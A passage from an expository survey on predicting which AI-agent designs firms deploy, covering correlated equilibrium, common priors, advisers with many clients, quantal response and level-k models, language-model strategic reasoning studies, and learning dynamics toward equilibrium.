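Safe improvements may be more useful to someone who sets the rules, such as a platform that wants to compare two versions of a market without predicting play in either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops methods for such comparisons. Sometimes one game is better no matter how the players would have played the other. But suppose the choice is between paying two people $5 each and letting them play Chicken, a game in which each hopes the other will give way. The better option can then depend on which equilibrium of Chicken they would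 have reached.

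## Correlated equilibrium: common signals and shared suppliers

A coin toss would be a simpler way to avoid a clash of formats than contracts or token games. Suppose a platform tosses a coin and recommends free language to both designers on heads and the structured format to both on tails. A designer that expects its rival to follow the recommendation does best to follow it too. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974).

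### When designers follow a recommendation

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a list of designs from a probability distribution $p$ that everyone knows, then privately tells each designer its own part of the list. Nobody has to obey, but each designer wants to as long as the others do. Formally, for every designer $i$, every design $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $a_i'$,

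$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

In the message-format example, let $p_{FS}$ be the probability that the mediator recommends free language to Designer 1 and the structured format to Designer 2, and define $p_{FF}$, $p_{SF}$ and $p_{SS}$ in the same way. Designer 1 follows both of its possible recommendations if

$$7p_{FF} \ge 5p_{FS} \quad\text{and}\quad 5p_{SS} \ge 7p_{SF},$$

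and Designer 2 follows both of its own if

$$5p_{FF} \ge 7p_{SF} \quad\text{and}\quad 7p_{SS} \ge 5p_{FS}.$$

The platform's coin sets $p_{FF}$ and $p_{SS}$ to 1/2 and the other two probabilities to zero, so all four inequalities hold easily. When the coin lands tails, Designer 1 gets 3 by following the recommendation and would get −2 by choosing free language instead. Each designer averages 4, compared with 11/12 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend the coin because it is fair and efficient, while each Nash equilibrium of this game has only one of these properties.

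A mediator can sometimes do better by telling the designers different things. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with a game of Chicken.

| | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| **Insist** | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

The mediator picks one of the three cells other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3. A player who hears "insist" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding gives it 4 on average and insisting gives it 3.5. Both players average 5. No Nash equilibrium, or average of Nash equilibria, gives both players that much. The scheme works only if the recommendations stay private, because a player told to yield would insist if it could see that the other had also been told to yield.

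### A larger set that is easier to compute

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If the players choose independently, a player learns nothing from a recommendation about what the others will do, and the inequality above becomes the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Any average of Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and the platform's coin flip is an example.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find than mixed Nash equilibria because the probabilities enter the inequalities only as a weighted sum, whereas the conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium multiply one player's unknown probabilities by another's. For two designers with thirteen models each, there are 169 probabilities and 312 inequalities, and standard linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This helps a platform choose a recommendation, but it doesn't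 show that designers left to themselves will behave as if they had received one.

A larger set of equilibria also makes a weaker prediction. In the message-format example, a mediator could recommend free language to both designers 30% of the time, the structured format to both 30% of the time, and each designer's own favorite format the remaining 40%. Both designers would strictly prefer to follow the recommendations, even though their formats would clash 40% of the time and each designer's payoff would average only 1.6. Correlated equilibrium rules out only clash rates above 37/72, or about 51%. The mixed Nash equilibrium has exactly that rate, so it is also the worst correlated equilibrium.

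In the bargaining-tool example, no designer would follow a recommendation to deploy a dominated design, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's 1987 paper shows that rational designers can end up in a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. In his model, each possible state of the world settles everything that anyone might be unsure of, including which design each designer deploys. The designers have a common prior over these states. Each designer learns something about the true state, and is rational if it deploys the design with the highest expected payoff given what it has learned. If all the designers are rational in every state, the prior probabilities of the combinations they deploy form a correlated equilibrium.

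The proof starts with all the states in which Designer 1 deploys free language. Different pieces of information may lead it to that choice, but given any of them, it expects at least as high a payoff from free language as from the structured format. The same is therefore true on average across all of them, and this averaged inequality is the one required for a recommendation of free language. The same argument works for every designer and every design. Because the prior is common, the same $p$ appears in everyone's inequalities.

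This theorem requires less of designers than Aumann and Brandenburger's later conditions for Nash equilibrium, because a designer doesn't have to know what its rival expects it to do. Aumann thinks this is more realistic, and calls mixed Nash equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" because they imply that all players act as if they knew one another's beliefs.

If designers have a common prior, correlated equilibrium is a more defensible default prediction than Nash equilibrium. But it predicts only probabilities, and a single encounter in the message-format example can still end in any of the four cells. These probabilities are the designers' beliefs before they learned anything, so an observer can use them as a forecast only after finding out what those beliefs were and with some reason to think they were accurate.

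The theorem is more useful in Maskin's three-by-three game, in which all nine outcomes are rationalizable. Player 1 would follow a recommendation to play an outer row only if the corner of that row where it gets 7 was at least two and a half times as likely as the corner where it gets 0. Player 2 has the same requirement for the outer columns, but it gets 7 in the corners where Player 1 gets 0. Both requirements can hold only if all four corners have probability zero. The inequalities then also rule out the cells beside the middle one, leaving only the Nash equilibrium.

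*'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a survey of the field, reports a similar result for firms that choose how much to produce, like those in Bernheim's example. Even with three firms, where rationality alone allows any output from zero to the monopoly level, Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium. In both games, the common prior makes a vague prediction definite.

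### The premise that critics reject

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that without the common prior, common knowledge of rationality implies only that players make rationalizable choices, where a player may believe that its rivals' choices are correlated. Aumann describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One would expect rational players to end up with 1 and −1, but with different priors, each can rationally expect to win 3 from the other. In the message-format example, different priors again allow both designers to insist on their own format and clash.

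Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asks what the prior represents. If it describes beliefs at a real moment before the players had received any information, the Bayesian theory that Aumann starts from gives no reason to expect that they agreed then, because it treats probabilities as personal. Each player would also have needed beliefs about its own future actions. If the prior is instead only a convenient notation for what the players now believe about one another, Gul argues that neither the assumption nor the theorem has a clear meaning.

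*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) discusses Aumann's reply that the earlier moment can be hypothetical. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities and revise them correctly, they must have a common prior. Hédoin objects that this merely restates the assumption, and he seems right. He also explains why players can't find the correct prior by agreeing on what counts as a reasonable one. Ann's best estimate of what Bob will do depends on how Bob forms his beliefs, so a standard for forming beliefs is correct for Ann only if she expects Bob to use it.

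Hédoin considers whether common priors could come from belonging to a community, though rationality alone doesn't require them. Firms that hire from the same places and follow the same trade press might form such a community. A newcomer with an unfamiliar kind of agent probably wouldn't belong to it, so Aumann's theorem is little help in predicting what the newcomer will deploy or what others will deploy against it.

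### Where a signal would come from

The most obvious source is a platform. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a central training platform could recommend different exploration schedules to different developers, so that their agents don't all explore the same way. The platform could make these recommendations privately, as the Chicken example requires.

Default settings and published leaderboards could also serve as signals. If a popular toolkit sets agents to the structured format, each designer may leave the setting alone because it expects the other to do the same. A leaderboard that changes from month to month could lead both designers to one format in March and the other in June. But these signals are public, so every designer knows what the others were told. Any choices they all want to stick to must then form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A public signal can help designers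 select a Nash equilibrium or alternate between several, but it can't produce the extra gains available in Chicken.

Designers must also expect others to respond to the signal. When the platform's coin favors structure, Designer 1 should choose structure, its less preferred format, only if it thinks there is at least a 7/12 chance (about 58%) that Designer 2 will choose it too. Forges and Ray describe laboratory experiments on whether people follow such advice. In one experiment with Chicken, participants followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. In another, they followed 75% of recommendations to yield but only 65% of recommendations to insist, although obeying gained them 3 on average in either case. Participants in Battle of the Sexes avoided clashes by following a public signal, but they followed recommendations less often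 when the two players' payoffs were more unequal. A compliance rate of 75% would be enough to make the platform's coin work, but the unequal payoffs of 5 and 3 might lower compliance.

Choices can also be correlated when nobody sends a signal. In Aumann's example, two players went to the same business school, and a third doesn't know what the school teaches. The third player expects the other two to act alike but can't tell how they will act. In one three-player game, this ignorance benefits everyone, because each player gets 2, while no Nash equilibrium gives anyone more than 1. If the third player knew what the other two would do, it could get 3 by changing its choice, so the outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

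### One adviser with many clients

Designers who buy advice from the same company are linked more closely than graduates of the same school. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few advisers, such as language model providers, each with a large population of clients. The clients meet at random in many copies of the same game, without knowing who advises their opponents, and do exactly what their adviser tells them. Each adviser chooses its instructions to maximize its own clients' total payoff, so the advisers are also playing a game with each other.

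If each adviser has clients in only one role, the outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the underlying game, including the mixed ones. Suppose one company advises all the sellers in a market and another advises all the buyers. The sellers' adviser gains nothing from treating buyers well, so it tells its clients to make their best reply to what buyers do on average, and the buyers' adviser does the same for the buyers. The Nash prediction therefore holds even when one company advises every seller.

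An adviser with clients on both sides of a game can change its outcome. In one of Shaki and colleagues' examples, clients play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One adviser has 90% of the clients in each role and the other has 10%. In the only equilibrium between the advisers, the large one tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large adviser's clients average −2.3 and the small adviser's −0.4, so both groups do better than the −4 they would get in the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

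A large share of the clients is a disadvantage in that game but can help in others. In a game where three players each make a choice and the majority share a prize, the larger of two advisers does better for its clients. In a third game, only groups of exactly four players who make the same choice can win. An adviser with 40% of the clients then earns them 12.25 each on average, compared with just under 10 for an adviser with 50% and nothing for one with 10%.

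A similar adviser could make the Nash prediction fail in the bargaining-tool example, even though each designer there has a dominant choice. Suppose everyone uses cheap models and the adviser has the same share $s$ of the clients in each role. If it tells its clients in Designer 2's role to leave out the price tool, each of them loses 0.05 and each of their opponents gains 0.72. Only a fraction $s$ of those opponents are also the adviser's clients, so the instruction raises its clients' total payoff if $0.72s > 0.05$. A share of about 7% is enough.

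This conclusion assumes that clients obey their advisers and that advisers try to raise their clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues defend both assumptions as approximations, noting that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment. They present the model as a possible future, not a description of current deployments, but they point to online advertising, where a few platforms place most bids and one platform may bid for several rival advertisers in the same auction. Clients might also change advisers, which the model doesn't allow. A firm might not notice a loss of 0.05, but the large adviser's clients in the prisoner's dilemma would have a strong reason to leave or disobey.

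Many more outcomes are possible if the same advisers interact repeatedly and are patient enough. Shaki and colleagues prove that the advisers can then approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Punishing an adviser that departs from the plan is difficult because the others see what clients do but not who advised them. In the proof, each adviser therefore takes a turn making random test moves, which help the others work out who departed.

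### Similar designs are not always in equilibrium

Clients of the same adviser may make matching choices without being in a correlated equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a client of the large adviser could raise its average payoff from −2.3 to −0.4 by defecting while everyone else followed instructions. It therefore has an incentive to disobey its own instruction, which violates the inequality required for correlated equilibrium.

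The same check applies when designers buy from one supplier. If the supplier sets all its agents to the structured format, both designers in the message-format example want to keep that setting, so their choices satisfy the definition. In the bargaining-tool example, if the supplier sells all its agents without a price tool, Designer 2 could gain 0.05 by adding one, so the choices don't satisfy the definition. The fact that many firms deploy similar agents therefore doesn't show that they are in equilibrium, because the firms may not have looked for an alternative or the supplier may not offer one.

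### Designers who reason alike

Two designers might use the same model to help them choose their agents, and each might conclude that the other will probably make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma from Tennenholtz's work on programs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a designer thinks its rival will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $4-3q$ from defecting, so cooperation looks better when $q$ is above 2/3. This reasoning is supported by evidential decision theory, under which a person should treat their own choice as evidence about the rest of the world.

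A causal decision theorist would reply that only the effects of a choice matter. The designer's decision doesn't change what its rival does, and defecting raises the designer's payoff by 1 whatever the rival does. Aumann similarly says that a player learns about what others will do from the information that led to its choice, not from the choice itself. Hédoin makes explicit the underlying assumption that a player's beliefs about the others must stay the same whichever of its own strategies it considers. Shaki and colleagues avoid the dispute because an adviser that instructs both players causes both choices.

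In the message-format example, reasoning alike can do harm. If both designers insist on their favorite format, or both give way, the formats clash. To match, they would need to reason alike about which format to use, which is difficult when they prefer different ones.

An observer needs to know which decision theory the designers follow, but doesn't have to settle which one is correct. Designers who follow evidential decision theory may deploy a dominated design, which neither Nash equilibrium nor correlated equilibrium allows.

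## Quantal response and limited steps of reasoning

In every equilibrium described so far, a designer deploys the best design given its beliefs, even if the next best is only 0.05 worse. In practice, a designer has to estimate what each design will earn, and it can easily get such a small difference wrong. Quantal response equilibrium allows for these errors. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models instead allow for designers who misjudge how far their rivals have thought ahead. Economists use these models to explain experiments in which people did not play Nash equilibria.

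### Errors that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, describe players who choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and who expect the others to do the same. In the most common version, the logit form, designer $i$ deploys design $a_i$ with probability

$$P_i(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda \bar u_i(a_i)}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda \bar u_i(a_i')}},$$

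where $\bar u_i(a_i)$ is the design's expected payoff given how often the rivals really choose each of their own designs. The number $\lambda$ is called the precision. At zero, the designer picks at random, and as the precision grows, it comes ever closer to always making its best reply. If one design is better than another by $d$, the designer is $e^{\lambda d}$ times as likely to choose it, so expensive errors are rare and cheap ones are common. Precision depends on the units of the payoffs. Someone who restates them in cents instead of dollars has to divide the precision by 100 to describe the same behavior.

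McKelvey and Palfrey prove that such an equilibrium always exists and approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. It also fits Harsanyi's framework of types. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain that if each player's errors are private information and everybody knows their distribution, a quantal response equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

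For designers, the natural source of error is limited testing. The logit formula describes a designer that misjudges each design's payoff by an independent random error and picks the design that looks best, provided the errors follow a particular bell-like curve with a standard deviation of $1.28/\lambda$. Suppose the payoff from a single negotiation varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a designer averages $n$ test runs of each design. The average is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which corresponds to a precision $\lambda$ of about $1.28\sqrt{n}$. Real averages follow a slightly different curve, but this changes the percentages below by at most two or three points.

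In the bargaining-tool example, Nash equilibrium predicts that Designer 1 will deploy the cheap model and Designer 2 the cheap model with the price tool. Solving the logit equations for both designers together gives these probabilities:

| Precision | Test runs per design | Designer 1: cheap | Designer 2: cheap with tool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | fewer than 1 | 78% | 41% | 32% |
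| 5 | about 15 | 99.9% | 56% | 56% |
| 20 | about 240 | over 99.9% | 73% | 73% |
| 50 | about 1,500 | over 99.9% | 92% | 92% |

At precision 5, Designer 1 almost never makes a mistake, because the cheap model is better by about 1.3. But against a cheap model, the tool raises Designer 2's payoff only from 3.85 to 3.90. Designer 2 is therefore only $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ times as likely to use the tool as to leave it out, and leaves it out about 44% of the time. The Nash outcome becomes 99% likely only at a precision of about 92, which would take more than 5,000 test runs of each design.

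These errors also matter to a platform considering banning the tool. Under the Nash prediction, the ban raises the designers' combined payoff by 0.67. At precision 5, the ban raises it by only about 0.38, because Designer 2 would often have left the tool out anyway.

Allowing for errors doesn't settle which format the designers choose in the message-format example. At precision 1, both designers use free language more than 99% of the time in one quantal response equilibrium, both use the structured format that often in another, and they choose different formats about half the time in a third. McKelvey and Palfrey propose choosing between such equilibria by starting from random play at precision zero and following the equilibrium as precision rises. In almost all games, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The message-format example is an exception because its symmetry takes the path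 to the mixed equilibrium. If Designer 1's payoff from matching on free language were 5.1 instead of 5, the path would lead to free language, but few designers know each other's payoffs accurately enough to rely on such a small difference.

### Thinking one step further than the rival

A level-k model starts with level-0 players, who choose without thinking about anyone else, usually at random. A level-1 player plays the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best reply to level 1, and so on. Students who programmed strategies for experiments sometimes worked through a similar sequence of best replies.

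Experimenters often use a guessing game called the beauty contest to measure how many steps of reasoning people take. Everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33, a level-2 player about 22 and a level-3 player about 15. In an early experiment, the guesses clustered around 37.

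Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004. In their model, a player doesn't assume that all its rivals are exactly one level below it. It makes its best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. A level-2 player knows the relative sizes of levels 0 and 1 but leaves out everyone at its own level or above. If $\tau$ is 1.5, it thinks that 40% of its rivals are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

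In a quantal response equilibrium, designers make mistakes but know how often their rivals will choose each design. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption that designers know this. In these models, every designer above level 0 thinks they have reasoned further than everyone else, which can't be true of all of them.

In the message-format example, a level-1 Designer 1 thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either format, so it insists on free language, where its expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the structured format. A level-1 Designer 2 insists on the structured format for the same reason. At level 2, each expects the other to insist and gives way, so at level 3 each expects the other to give way and insists again. Two designers at the same level therefore always choose different formats, however high that level is. More generally, if both designers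 insist with the same probability $p$, their formats match with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than half.

The cognitive hierarchy model gives almost the same result as the mixed Nash equilibrium here. With $\tau = 1.5$, about 59% of designers insist, against 58% in the mixed equilibrium, and the formats clash about 51% of the time in both. But in the cognitive hierarchy model, only the level-0 designers choose at random.

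These predictions depend heavily on what level-0 designers do. If they leave a popular toolkit on its default setting, and that default is the structured format, designers at every higher level choose the structured format too and nobody clashes. An observer using a level-k model therefore has to know what designers would do without thinking about their rivals. That may be easier to find out than what each designer expects of the others, because defaults are public.

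Level-k models make the same prediction as Nash equilibrium in the bargaining-tool example, because designers at every level above 0 choose the dominant design. The predictions differ in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game about the quality of a service, where elimination takes seven rounds to reach zero. If level-0 designers choose the top quality, 7, a level-1 designer chooses 6, a level-2 designer chooses 5, and only a level-7 designer chooses 0. If designers reason one or two steps ahead, the service will be quite good.

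### Predicting what people do

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's actual choices in the rest, so that a model couldn't score well just by being flexible enough to fit the first set. They repeated this with different divisions of the games.

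In 82% of the games, people made choices to which every Nash equilibrium gave a probability of zero, and a single such choice would have ruled the theory out. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random, and estimated how often. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average, best and worst scores. With this adjustment, Nash equilibrium predicted choices less well than all five behavioral models in all but two data sets. Even when they used the equilibrium that best fit the observed choices, it did significantly worse than the leading model in all but four.

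The leading model, quantal level-k, assumes that players reason only a limited number of steps and make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models on some data sets and worse on others, including the combined data set. A simpler variant of quantal level-k, built on the cognitive hierarchy model, predicted better than quantal level-k itself.

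Some of the estimates seem hard to take literally. Camerer, Ho and Chong had recommended an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated between 0.51 and 0.59, which would put more than half of all players at level 0. Perhaps many of these players did think about their opponents but made mistakes, which the cognitive hierarchy model by itself can only treat as random play.

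Nash equilibrium did well in one data set whose participants were senior students of finance and accounting. It also did well in some games from a study by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who paired games where people played close to equilibrium with slightly altered versions where they didn't. A model that predicts one game well can therefore fail in a very similar one. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) supports this with 93,460 choices in games written as payoff tables. Models that used neural networks to adjust the amount of noise or the depth of reasoning to each game predicted better than models that used the same values for every game. It would be unwise, then, to apply a precision estimated from laboratory games to the choice of AI agents.

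Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, report a result more favorable to Nash equilibrium. They defined 883,320 new games by varying the rules of a game in which each player requests a sum of money and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They predicted people's choices with a language model, GPT-4o, instructed to reason to various depths, and tuned the mix of instructions on data from the original game. In the average game, these simulated players gave the choices people made 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The ratios suggest that Nash equilibrium did slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model, possibly because many of the games had a dominant choice.

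The people in these experiments usually played for small sums, while a firm has more at stake and more time to think. But like a firm deploying an agent for the first time, the players had to choose without having seen their opponents play.

### The objection that quantal response can fit anything

Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that quantal response equilibrium "should replace Nash as the static benchmark". Haile and colleagues question how impressive its good fit is. They prove that if the errors can follow any distribution with an average of zero, quantal response equilibrium can match any behavior in any game, as long as every choice has some chance of being made. This remains true even if the errors for different choices must be independent.

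Their construction works like this in the bargaining-tool example, without the expensive models. Suppose 90% of firms in Designer 2's position leave out the tool, although it would earn them 0.05 more. The construction assumes that each firm judges its payoff with the tool correctly but misjudges its payoff without it, by +0.06 with probability 90% and by −0.54 with probability 10%. These errors average zero, but 90% of firms think they are 0.01 better off without the tool, so they leave it out. Choosing different errors would explain any other percentage, so a good fit in one game is no evidence for the theory.

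The usual reply is that nobody lets the errors vary so freely. In the logit form, they all follow the same distribution, and a better design must be chosen more often than a worse one. If 90% of firms left out the tool and the payoffs in the table were right, logit quantal response equilibrium would be wrong. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a book chapter on the theory, argues that even without a particular formula, one can get strong restrictions by requiring choice probabilities to respond to payoffs in a few intuitive ways. Haile and colleagues accept that the logit form can rule out a great deal, especially in games with more than two choices per player. They present their theorem as a problem for testing the idea, not as a refutation of it, and suggest assuming that the errors stay similar across related games and then checking whether behavior changes as predicted.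 Wright and Leyton-Brown's method has a similar advantage, because it tests a model on games it wasn't fitted to.

These replies show that the theory can be tested, but the restrictions might still be false for designers. Suppose that the price tool loses Designer 2 0.05 in 99 deals out of 100 and gains it about 10 in the other, so the tool is still worth 0.05 on average. A designer that runs 15 tests has an 86% chance of never seeing the large gain. Most designers would then make the same mistake of leaving out the better design. The logit form doesn't allow most designers to choose the worse design, yet rare large gains and losses seem quite likely in negotiation.

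### Whether strong AI makes Nash sufficient

If quantal response and limited steps of reasoning describe only human weakness, they may soon not apply to designers who have good AI. In 2015, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research as an attempt to build the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. If firms can now get advice from something close to that agent, they may err so little that Nash equilibrium predicts their choices accurately enough.

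AI has reduced some kinds of error. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) tested six models on the beauty contest and two similar games. The models trained to reason step by step often reasoned as deeply as human players or more deeply, and newer models have since overtaken the best of them. AI can also run the thousands of tests that a precise estimate requires, although a designer may not find them worth paying for. If each test costs 0.01, testing two designs 1,500 times each costs 30, which is as much as the price tool earns in 600 deals. A firm that expects to make only a hundred deals would be sensible to skip the tests and remain unsure which design is better.

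Failures by small models are weak evidence on this question. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a model with nine billion parameters did well on famous games but came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of unnamed games with two choices per player, and in 2% of those with five. But a strong model can write a short program that solves such games exactly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of strategic behavior have typically used models without tools or added reasoning methods, so they probably understate what a designer's assistant can do.

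But better players don't necessarily play closer to Nash equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes an experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18 in the beauty contest. If everyone else averages 37, the target is about 25, so 18 is a much better guess than the equilibrium choice of 0. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 simple programs, which 411 people had also faced. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did, by working out their opponents' habits and exploiting them. A player that followed the Nash equilibrium would have chosen at random and won a third of the rounds.

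A designer most needs its AI adviser to make a good guess about the rival, and the evidence that AI models can do this is mixed. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built four games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move, so a player's move shows how many steps ahead it reasoned. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When they told a model how deeply its opponent reasoned, it chose a move within one level of the correct one at least 80% of the time in every game. The models' mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, and they rarely got a best reply wrong.

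The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. They were still right 80% to 91% of the time in a money-request game, but only 10% to 18% of the time in an auction where everyone pays their bid, and less than 3% of the time in a game where two players make claims on a fixed sum. Against an opponent that didn't reason at all, they sometimes took several unnecessary reasoning steps, even when they had identified the opponent correctly. A designer's adviser would often have less evidence than the models did, because the rival hasn't deployed anything yet.

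The remaining errors also don't look like the random noise in the logit formula. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models play a bluffing game and found that some bluffed 11% of the time when they could and others 73%. A model's own usual rate of bluffing predicted its next move at least as well as any of the Nash or quantal response equilibria they tried. Rewording the instructions raised one model's rate from 8% to about 65% and left another's unchanged. The models they tested are no longer the strongest, but if newer ones have similar habits, knowing which model each designer consults would help an observer, and a single precision for all designers would not capture the differences between models.

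Better reasoning also can't prevent the clash in the message-format example, since two designers who reason equally far still clash. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of fifteen studies that compare language models with people, reports that GPT-4 and other older models did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes. Newer models may have caught up.

AI could still bring designers closer to equilibrium by changing what they expect of each other. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that in a three-player beauty contest, 4.2% of people chose 0 when playing against other people and 15.3% did when playing against language models. Designers who know their rivals take AI advice may likewise expect them to reason well. If that expectation is widespread, the Nash prediction would be more accurate in a game like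 the one about service quality.

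## Learning dynamics: where repeated redesign leads

Players in the quantal response and level-k models choose once, without seeing their rivals play. Designers can replace an agent that does badly, and the best-known defense of Nash equilibrium as a description of behavior relies on this. According to that defense, designers reach equilibrium by trying designs out, copying firms that do well and dropping designs that lose money until nobody can gain by switching alone, so they don't have to deduce it. Equilibrium requires correct beliefs, as Fudenberg and Levine (2009) note in *Learning and Equilibrium*, and designers might learn these from experience when they can't work them out by reasoning.

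*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) quotes the informal version of this defense as "the players will eventually get there". Whether they do depends on the game and on how designers revise their choices.

### Four ways to revise a design

Under best-reply dynamics, each designer replies to what its rivals last released:

$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^t).$$

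In the message-format example, suppose Designer 1 starts with free language and Designer 2 with the structured format. Designer 1's best reply is to switch to the structured format, and Designer 2's is to switch to free language. They both switch, so their formats clash again, and at the next release they both switch back. They mismatch forever and lose 2 every round, although each always makes a best reply to the other's last release.

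The clash would end at once if the designers took turns. If only Designer 1 revises its agent, the formats match and neither designer wants to change again. But the designer that revises gets 3 and the other gets 5, so each would rather wait. Random timing can also end the clash. If each designer revises its agent in a given month with probability $r$, the chance that exactly one does so is $2r(1-r)$. The clash lasts two months on average when $r$ is 1/2, but more than ten months when $r$ is 0.95, which might happen if both revise whenever their supplier releases a new model.

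Fictitious play uses the whole record instead of the last release. Each designer picks the design that would have done best on average against everything its rival has deployed so far:

$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_{a_i} \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^s).$$

This doesn't end the clash either. Suppose both designers insist on their own formats in the first round, and each favors its own whenever the record leaves it indifferent. In the first twelve rounds, Designer 1 uses free language seven times and Designer 2 uses it five times, which are exactly the proportions in the mixed equilibrium. But Designer 1 uses free language only when Designer 2 doesn't, so the formats clash in all twelve rounds and keep clashing after that.

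The endless clash depends on perfect symmetry. If Designer 1's record began with half an imaginary observation of free language, the formats would match in the fourth round and stay matched. Real designers are unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, so they are unlikely to clash forever. The example matters more as a warning that an observer who looks at each designer's record separately could wrongly conclude that the two are in equilibrium.

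Replicator dynamics describe imitation in a large population. Let $x_a$ be the share of firms in one role that use design $a$, $u(a)$ the design's current average payoff and $\bar u$ the average payoff of all the firms in that role. The share then changes at the rate

$$\dot x_a = x_a\,[u(a) - \bar u],$$

so designs that do better than average spread and the others shrink. Applied to two populations of firms in the message-format example, this almost always leads to a match. If 60% of the firms in Designer 1's role and 50% of those in Designer 2's role start with free language, everyone ends up using it, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. If they add up to less, everyone ends up with the structured format.

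No-regret learning is a family of rules defined by what they achieve. Designer $i$'s average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{a_i'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big],$$

and a no-regret rule ensures that this average ends up at zero or below, whatever the rivals do. A common one is multiplicative weights. The designer picks each design with some probability, and after each round it multiplies that probability by $e^{\eta u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^t)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learning rate $\eta$, which firms can set themselves, determines how quickly it reacts. Fictitious play fails the no-regret test. In the twelve clashing rounds, either format used throughout would have earned 11/12 per round instead of −2, so each designer's average regret is about 2.92.

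### Coarse correlated equilibrium

When every designer follows a no-regret rule, the long-run frequencies of the combinations they deploy approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A probability distribution $p$ over combinations of designs belongs to this set if, for every designer $i$ and every fixed design $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

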